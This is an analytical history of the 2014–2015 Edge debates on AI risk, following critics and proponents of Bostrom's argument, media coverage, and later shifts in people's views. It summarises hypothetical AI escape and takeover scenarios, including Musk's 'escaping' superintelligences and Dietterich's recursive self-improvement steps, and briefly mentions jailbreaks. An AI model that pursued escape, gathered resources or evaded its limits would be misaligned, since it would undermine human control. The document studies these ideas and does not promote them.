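Steven Pinker had already argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. In his 2015 answer on Edge, he also doubted that anyone would ever have a lasting commercial reason to duplicate a human being. He argued that a car maker doesn't have to copy the horse, and that a device that predicts epidemics doesn't have to attract a mate or avoid rotting meat. He called fears of runaway computers "a waste of emotional energy", closer to the Y2K bug than to the Manhattan Project.

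Companies have not tried to copy human appetites, but they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on general-purpose models, because one system that can write software, translate and discuss a medical scan proved more valuable to them than many separate devices. Bostrom's argument depends only on that kind of general ability. The Y2K comparison doesn't clearly help Pinker either, since programmers worked for years to fix the bug before the deadline. Pinker also thought people had a long time to plan. According to Kumon and Hagi, he put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, which would mean 2030 to 2040. Some of the people building AI now expect it sooner.

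Other contributors hoped that intelligence would make machines kind. In an essay excerpted by MIRI, Dirk Helbing, who studies social systems with computers, predicted that thinking machines would learn to cooperate and might develop better ethics than ours. The psychologists Jessica Tracy and Kristin Laurin reasoned on Edge that machines competing for electricity and bandwidth would do best by forming alliances. The machines might then develop a shared sense of self and, with it, some care for humans, though Tracy and Laurin had doubts, given how little empathy people often show. These essays dispute the orthogonality thesis without naming it. Their weak point is that cooperation benefits parties that need each other, and a machine far more capable than humans might need only other machines.

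Norvig engaged most directly with Bostrom's arguments. In *Ask Not Can Machines Think, Ask How Machines Fit Into The Mechanisms*, Norvig (2015) conceded that a system built to maximise expected utility will go wrong if its designers describe the wrong desires. He denied that this problem was peculiar to AI, noting that the framers of the US Constitution allowed slavery and that more than 600,000 people died in correcting their error. He also took up Bostrom's "speed superintelligence", which thinks like a human but a thousand times faster. Norvig had spent an hour thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure the faster mind would have failed too. He added that, according to complexity theory, some problems can't be computed in practice, however clever the solver.

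The point about hard problems is correct, but a machine could be dangerous without solving all of them if it outdid people at things like persuasion, planning and earning money. The slavery example also supports either side. Americans could still amend the Constitution, though it took a civil war, whereas Bostrom fears a system that can stop anyone from changing it. Norvig worried most about unemployment and inequality. The rapid rise in machine capability that he thought possible has since happened, and economists still disagree about how many jobs it has eliminated.

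In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) challenged the idea that recent successes were steps towards general intelligence. He accepted that chess programs beat every human, but noted that they can't explain a move or teach a pupil. Similarly, a program might label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy without knowing where in it the baby was. A jumble of baby parts could fool the program, and it couldn't help a robot change a nappy.

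Some of those examples were soon out of date. Within about three years, neural networks could trace the outline of each object in a picture. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, beat a leading conventional program while examining far fewer positions. Systems that combine language and vision can now describe an image in detail and discuss a chess game in words, though not always reliably. Robots have been much slower to master physical care. Brooks called fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded", which is hard to reconcile with his admission that nobody knew how hard the missing pieces would be or how long they would take.

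The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, compared the idea of an AI takeover to an urban legend, with just enough scientific plausibility to support a frightening punch line. He thought people should instead fear a nearer danger, that they will hand decisions to machines that don't understand what they are doing. Each step is sensible; for example, a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic program invites a malpractice suit, so doctors will defer to it. Over time people lose their own skills and begin to credit the machine with an understanding it lacks.

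Dennett had good reason to worry about misplaced trust. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers whose brief cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. But Dennett's own example, IBM's Watson, disappointed hospitals, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. The essay offers little answer to Bostrom beyond the comparison with a legend, and Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, complained that Dennett had changed the subject. The two dangers can also reinforce each other, because people used to deferring to weak systems will find it harder to keep control of strong ones.

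### Essays between the two sides

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, took the "intelligence explosion" seriously enough to break it into parts. In this scenario, machines design better machines, which design better ones still. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, objected to talk of AI as if it were a kind of "Smartonium" that blows up when enough of it is in one place. According to the excerpts that MIRI published, an explosion would require a system to repeat four steps:

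1. It runs experiments on the world.
2. It discovers simplifying structures that let it get around calculations too large to carry out.
3. It designs and builds new computing mechanisms and algorithms.
4. It gives those creations autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the process.

Dietterich considered only the fourth step dangerous. He proposed limiting the resources that an automated designer can pass on, as engineers already do when they test new devices. He dismissed stories of a devious system talking people into giving it more resources.

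By late 2026 AI systems were writing much of the code at the companies that build them and running some of the experiments, so parts of the first three steps are now ordinary work. People still control the largest supplies of computing power, but companies give AI agents accounts, budgets and permission to start other agents because these make the agents more useful. The kind of limits Dietterich wanted may therefore be hard to keep, even if they are easy to build. In another of MIRI's 32 essays, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach expected every large corporation and government to feel forced to use generally intelligent machines once such machines were feasible.

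The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who had also replied to Lanier, wrote about machines that their makers don't understand. Programmers know each instruction, but a program carries out billions of them, and the code doesn't show how it will behave. Because the machines act like us, people assume they think like us, and don't notice when a system is working on problems it handles badly. They allowed that an all-powerful machine might eventually be a worry, but wanted to deal first with machines making decisions they aren't intelligent enough to make.

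Their concern overlaps with Dennett's, but it also matters for Bostrom's argument, since people who can't tell how a system reaches its decisions will struggle to check its goals. Researchers have since developed a field called interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. They can now trace some of the processing in large models, but no one can yet fully explain it.

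Kate Jeffery, a neuroscientist at University College London, argued that we want machines to be like us but better, and that these two aims conflict. She reasoned that a machine must predict how people will behave if it is to help them in daily life. It will therefore learn templates for young and old, men and women, black and white, and these come close to the prejudices its makers hoped to leave out. Researchers have since found such stereotypes in many language models. Jeffery also expected that if designers forbade machines to harm anyone, people would soon work out how to remove the limits to gain an advantage. Chatbot users now do something similar when they "jailbreak" a model by wording requests to get around its safety training. Her argument describes a version of the value alignment problem that applies to household helpers and does not depend on superintelligence.

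## How far did the debates travel, and whom did they influence?

### Musk's withdrawn comment

In mid-November 2014 a comment by Elon Musk appeared beneath Lanier's talk and soon disappeared, within minutes according to Business Insider's *ELON MUSK*. Musk wrote that AI, by which he didn't mean narrow AI, was advancing at a pace "close to exponential". He said people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had no idea how fast it was moving. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, "10 years at most". He added that the leading companies recognised the danger, but that it "remains to be seen" whether they could stop bad "digital superintelligences" from escaping onto the internet.

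A Reddit user called Buck-Nasty posted a screenshot of Musk's comment, and it spread quickly. Some readers doubted that Musk had written it, and one in the LessWrong thread *Musk on AGI Timeframes* guessed that a crank had sent it to Edge in his name. Musk's spokespeople then confirmed that he had written it as an email to Brockman, not for publication, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*. The copies that circulated differ slightly. The version in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has "artificial general intelligence" where others have "artificial intelligence", and it includes a sentence in which Musk says he is normally "super pro technology".

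Reporters changed the message more than the copyists did. Business Insider's headline said killer robots would arrive within five years, and the article described them deciding for themselves to kill people. Musk's comment mentions neither robots nor killing. The Daily Mail's headline, which a reader quoted on LessWrong, also described robots killing "us all". Business Insider called Edge a "futurology site" and didn't mention Lanier, who had complained in the talk about this kind of story. People who learned of the exchange this way found out little except that Musk was frightened. Edge also wasn't Musk's main outlet. Metz describes him as spreading his warnings in television interviews and on social media, and another LessWrong reader thought that the comedian Stephen Colbert had just brought AI risk to a far larger public by making fun of the warnings on television.

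Musk's forecast is hard to score because he didn't say what would count as seriously dangerous. One LessWrong reader suggested that narrow AI could prove him right by eliminating a tenth of all jobs. Another replied that ordinary policy could deal with such problems. Musk's talk of escaping superintelligences suggests he meant something much bigger, and nothing like that had happened when the five years ran out in November 2019, or when the ten ran out in November 2024. In *Elon Musk's wildest predictions about the future*, Chirinos (2022) thought the prediction might still come true in the two years left.

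He did better on the pace of progress. In 2014, a reader with a technical background objected that the field faced massive hurdles, "not 5-10 year hurdles", but ChatGPT came out eight years later.

Musk has kept making forecasts. In 2017 he expected AI to outdo people at every task between 2030 and 2040. Fortune (2024) reported that by April 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than humans by the following year. He had previously given 2029 as the date for full artificial general intelligence. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview, he said AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans would no longer be in control in ten. He had given Brockman the same figures of five and ten years almost twelve years earlier, but for less specific events.

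### Coverage of the 2015 question

The Annual Question got calmer and longer coverage, much of it in the contributors' own words. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* printed nine answers in three parts from 16 to 18 January 2015. The contributors were the computer scientists David Gelernter and Peter Norvig, the novelist Douglas Coupland, Alison Gopnik, the musician Brian Eno, the linguist Daniel Everett, the physicist Seth Lloyd, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and the psychologist Susan Blackmore. The selection included neither Bostrom nor Pinker, and no contributor with ties to FLI. In Madrid, *El Mundo* picked Bostrom, Dennett, Wilczek and Pinker on 18 January and introduced them with Hawking's warning, so its readers could find Bostrom's case next to two of its best-known critics.

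*What do psychologists think about machines that think?* (Rhodes, 2015) gave psychologists a one-sided picture of AI risk. It summarised several of their colleagues' answers for *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Pinker and Michael Shermer dismissed the fear of hostile machines. Arnold Trehub denied that machines can think at all, because no machine has a point of view. Molly Crockett hoped that machines might compare one person's welfare with another's, which utilitarian ethics requires but people find hard. Athena Vouloumanos imagined machines doing the shopping and cleaning, and perhaps eventually our jobs and our art. Rhodes never mentions Bostrom, so readers got two rebuttals of AI risk without Bostrom's argument for it.

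The technology site io9 was more sympathetic to those worried about AI. Gizmodo's io9 article *Edge Asks The Intellects* called the exchange encouraging despite the "naysayers" and quoted Bostrom's appeal for talented people to work on controlling superintelligence. The writer still thought dangerous AI was decades away.

Most of the other known coverage comes from a page of clippings that Edge keeps. A publisher's collection of its own press tends to leave out evidence of indifference, and eight of the 26 dated items in this one were written by people who had answered the question. Gopnik used her *Wall Street Journal* column to ask whether machines could learn as well as three-year-olds, which she found a better question than whether they could think. The astrophysicist Mario Livio urged people to read all the answers. Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, publicised his own essay on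 taking parental pride in our machines. The Israeli academic Sheizaf Rafaeli told readers that he had been delighted to be invited. Another item, about Joshua Bongard, came from his university.

These writers' columns extended Edge's reach to their own readers, but are weak evidence of interest from outside Brockman's circle. Kumon and Hagi's study in Japan is better evidence, because two researchers with no essay to promote thought the answers worth coding one by one. A hostile column from February 2015, among the clippings, is also better evidence. Its writer complained that people are asked to accept a future of robots and superior AI before any of it exists, and thought only Lanier and Brooks worth reading in the November exchange.

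*What to Think About Machines That Think* came out in the autumn of 2015, and the German publisher S. Fischer brought out a translation in 2017. Reviewers liked the book but didn't always read it closely. One wrote in July 2015 that a thinking computer was "possible and, therefore, inevitable" and claimed that every contributor agreed. He or she named Freeman Dyson as one of the stars, although Dyson had denied that such machines were likely any time soon. A more careful reviewer reported in February 2016 that few contributors were as pessimistic as Hawking but that most wanted people to think ahead. A Boston bookseller said in December 2015 that she was selling "lots of" copies.

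Maria Popova, another contributor, praised the book in The Marginalian's *What to Think About Machines That Think*. She quoted a dozen essays at length, including her own, but nothing by Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark or Yudkowsky. The passage closest to their argument came from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who compared thinking machines to governments and corporations. People design these to serve the common good, but they develop their own goals, which never quite match the designers' intentions. Hillis called building the right values into machines a hard design problem. Someone who knew the book only from this review could have understood the alignment problem but would not have learned that it might end in extinction.

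### Sam Harris's account

Coverage shows only that people could have come across the arguments on Edge. Evidence of influence has to come from people who say Edge changed their minds, or from later work that reveals it. Sam Harris is a good test case because he was new to the subject when he answered the 2015 question and has kept returning to it since.

Harris says in his talk *Artificial Intelligence* that he had given AI little thought before Musk, a friend, called it perhaps the greatest threat to human survival. Many people took this for hyperbole, but Harris knew how closely Musk followed technical detail and took the warning seriously, though he wasn't sure what he thought himself. Musk then brought him to FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, where even researchers who wanted to calm people down expected alarming progress soon. When Harris got home, the Edge question "just happened to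 be" about AI, and he wrote an essay to summarize his new view.

By this account, Harris changed his mind before he wrote for Edge, influenced by a friend and a conference. He names Edge as a place where one heard that nothing very frightening would happen for 50 to 100 years. He was speaking from memory in a talk, and people simplify such stories, but the order fits the dates, since the conference took place in early January and the answers went online in the middle of the month.

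Edge gave Harris a reason to write his view down, though it wasn't the source of that view. He posted the essay on his blog, and The Daily Beast reprinted it. In it, he concludes that we seem to be building "a God" and should wonder whether it will be a good one. He closed his 2016 TED talk with almost the same line, asking people to make sure it is "a god we can live with" (Future of Life Institute, 2016). Harris thus brought material from a short Edge essay to much larger audiences. In *AI Utopia*, a podcast episode with Bostrom, Harris (2024) was still discussing why smart people fail to see the risk.

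### What people reused

Pinker's line about "alpha-male psychology" is the easiest passage from the debates to trace. He first used it in his reply to Lanier in November 2014 and repeated it in his answer to the 2015 question. Rhodes quoted it in January 2015. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted it in a February 2017 column and credited the Edge answer by name. His column argued that AI doomsday stories rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence.

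That is a clear case of reuse, but Shermer already held the view he was quoting. He had replied to Lanier alongside Pinker, and in his own 2015 answer he argued that evolution built emotions into people and that nobody will build them into machines. Pinker repeated the argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), again distinguishing being intelligent from wanting something. The passage was memorable and easy to quote, and it helped people who doubted AI risk, so Edge spread objections to Bostrom's argument as well as the argument itself.

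The blog post on variance minimisation directly took up Russell's warning about variables left out of an objective, and in 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell developed the same idea further in a mathematical model. In their model, everything people value draws on limited resources, but the system optimises only some of those things. They worked out the conditions under which continued optimisation makes people worse off overall, because the system keeps taking resources from whatever its objective omits.

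The resemblance to Russell's Edge comment is close, but Hadfield-Menell had been Russell's doctoral student at Berkeley and could have picked up the idea in conversation. Russell also developed the idea in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His students would very likely have learned it without the Edge comment, but the comment gave other people a short, public statement to cite.

### The overlap with the Future of Life Institute

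At least eight people connected with FLI answered the 2015 question, three more than Kumon and Hagi listed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre had helped to found FLI in 2014, months before Lanier's talk. Nick Bostrom, Martin Rees, Stuart Russell, George Church and Frank Wilczek sat on its scientific advisory board. Nearly all of the eight were involved with the subject before the debates of 2014–2015 began, so the debates cannot have helped to recruit them. Rees had published *Our Final Hour* in 2003, and Bostrom had spent years on the subject before his book appeared. Tallinn was one of the largest donors to MIRI before it dropped the name Singularity Institute in 2013. Russell and Wilczek had written the spring 2014 newspaper article with Tegmark and Hawking.

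The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Rees had co-founded at Cambridge in 2012, was another such link. It listed seven of its advisers among the contributors, including Russell, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, Gopnik and George Church. Advisers evidently didn't have to give gloomy answers, since Gopnik stressed how far machines lagged behind small children and Church wrote about rights for AIs.

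The FLI contributors who wrote about AI risk used Edge as an outlet, and Bostrom openly used it to recruit others. He wanted to bring "top minds" into the field early, so that they would be in place once the nature of the problem became clearer. He also told readers that by the time they saw his comment, the first large meeting on a technical research agenda for AI safety would just have taken place, which matches FLI's conference. io9 passed the announcement on to its readers, so at least one path from FLI through Edge to the general public is well documented. This doesn't show whether anyone entered the field as a result. Harris moved along the same path in the opposite direction, toward FLI.

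Edge may have mattered less visibly as a circle of physicists, writers and entrepreneurs who had known one another for years. In a separate conversation with Edge, Tallinn talked about his Soviet childhood and his physics degree and spoke of an "existential risk ecosystem". Such a network depends on introductions, which seldom leave a public record.

### Outsiders and experts

Accounts from the period and later histories mostly credit influences other than Edge for the spread of AI risk arguments. In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* attributed the media's excitement to Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides the study of existential risk into three waves and traces the first two to movements that began outside Edge: transhumanism, which wants people to overcome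 their biological limits through technology, and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, has looked most closely at the kind of person Edge brought together. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos 2019) examines warnings about AI from prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018. Galanos calls them "expanding experts" because they carry authority earned in one field into another. The study follows their statements from the press into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and finds AI experts largely missing from the debate. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos 2023) names Hawking, Musk, Bill Gates and Tegmark in describing how the warnings spread after Bostrom's best-seller, and notes that proposals for regulating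 AI and robotics often cited Hawking. That description mentions Kevin Kelly for an article in *Wired*, but doesn't mention Edge.

In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos says that Hawking and Musk popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming. Galanos also argues, in *AI hype and experts* (2019), that Bostrom's book relies on suspicious data about what experts believe.

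The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had criticized the same data in 2016 and run his own survey, which he took to show that experts weren't worried about superintelligence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that the book had made an impact because of its explanation of the danger, not its surveys. This is a good reply on the question of goals, since an argument about what a capable system would do with the wrong objective doesn't depend on how many experts agree with it. The reply is weaker on timing, because Bostrom did use expert surveys there and a biased sample would matter.

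The complaint that the messengers came from outside AI applies only partly to Edge. By Kumon and Hagi's count, only about one author in eight was an AI specialist, so most were outsiders. But Russell, Norvig, Brooks and Dietterich all contributed, and they disagreed with one another. Outsiders also weren't confined to the worried side, since Pinker, Dennett and Shermer didn't build AI systems either.

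Galanos's 2023 thesis, based on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, shows that specialists have interests of their own. The interviewees feared that hype would lead the public to expect or dread more than they could deliver, yet many admitted to exaggerating their own promises a little to win funding. The objection has also lost some force since 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, began warning about existential risk himself. Galanos discusses this change in a later talk. Hinton's warnings don't vindicate everything Hawking and Musk said, but they show that the worry isn't limited to outsiders.

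### Later positions

Some consequential conversations about AI risk took place in private. In January 2016, weeks after Musk and others had launched OpenAI, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote to Musk about the new company's enthusiasm for open-source AI. In the message, which Internal Tech Emails has published, Hassabis warned that giving the technology away was no "panacea" for safety and might even increase the danger. He included a link to a post on the blog Slate Star Codex that made the case. A short piece of writing had reached someone able to act on it, but it didn't come from Edge, so the exchange isn't evidence of Edge's influence.

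Lanier's views changed little. In his 2023 *New Yorker* essay "There Is No A.I.", he again described these systems as a way of combining people's work and argued for crediting and paying those people.

In 2015 Dennett compared the idea of an AI takeover to an urban legend. But in May 2023 he wrote in *The Atlantic* that "counterfeit people", meaning AI systems that pass for human, threatened human freedom and that governments should outlaw them. The same month he signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and another DeepMind co-founder, Shane Legg, signed it too.

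In the *Atlantic* essay, Dennett repeated his 2015 fear that people would trust machines that only seem to understand. He went further by signing the statement, because in 2015 he had treated the more dramatic danger as a distraction. Dennett, who died in April 2024, signed it eight years after answering Brockman's question and six months after the release of ChatGPT. The release is much more likely than the question to have changed his mind.
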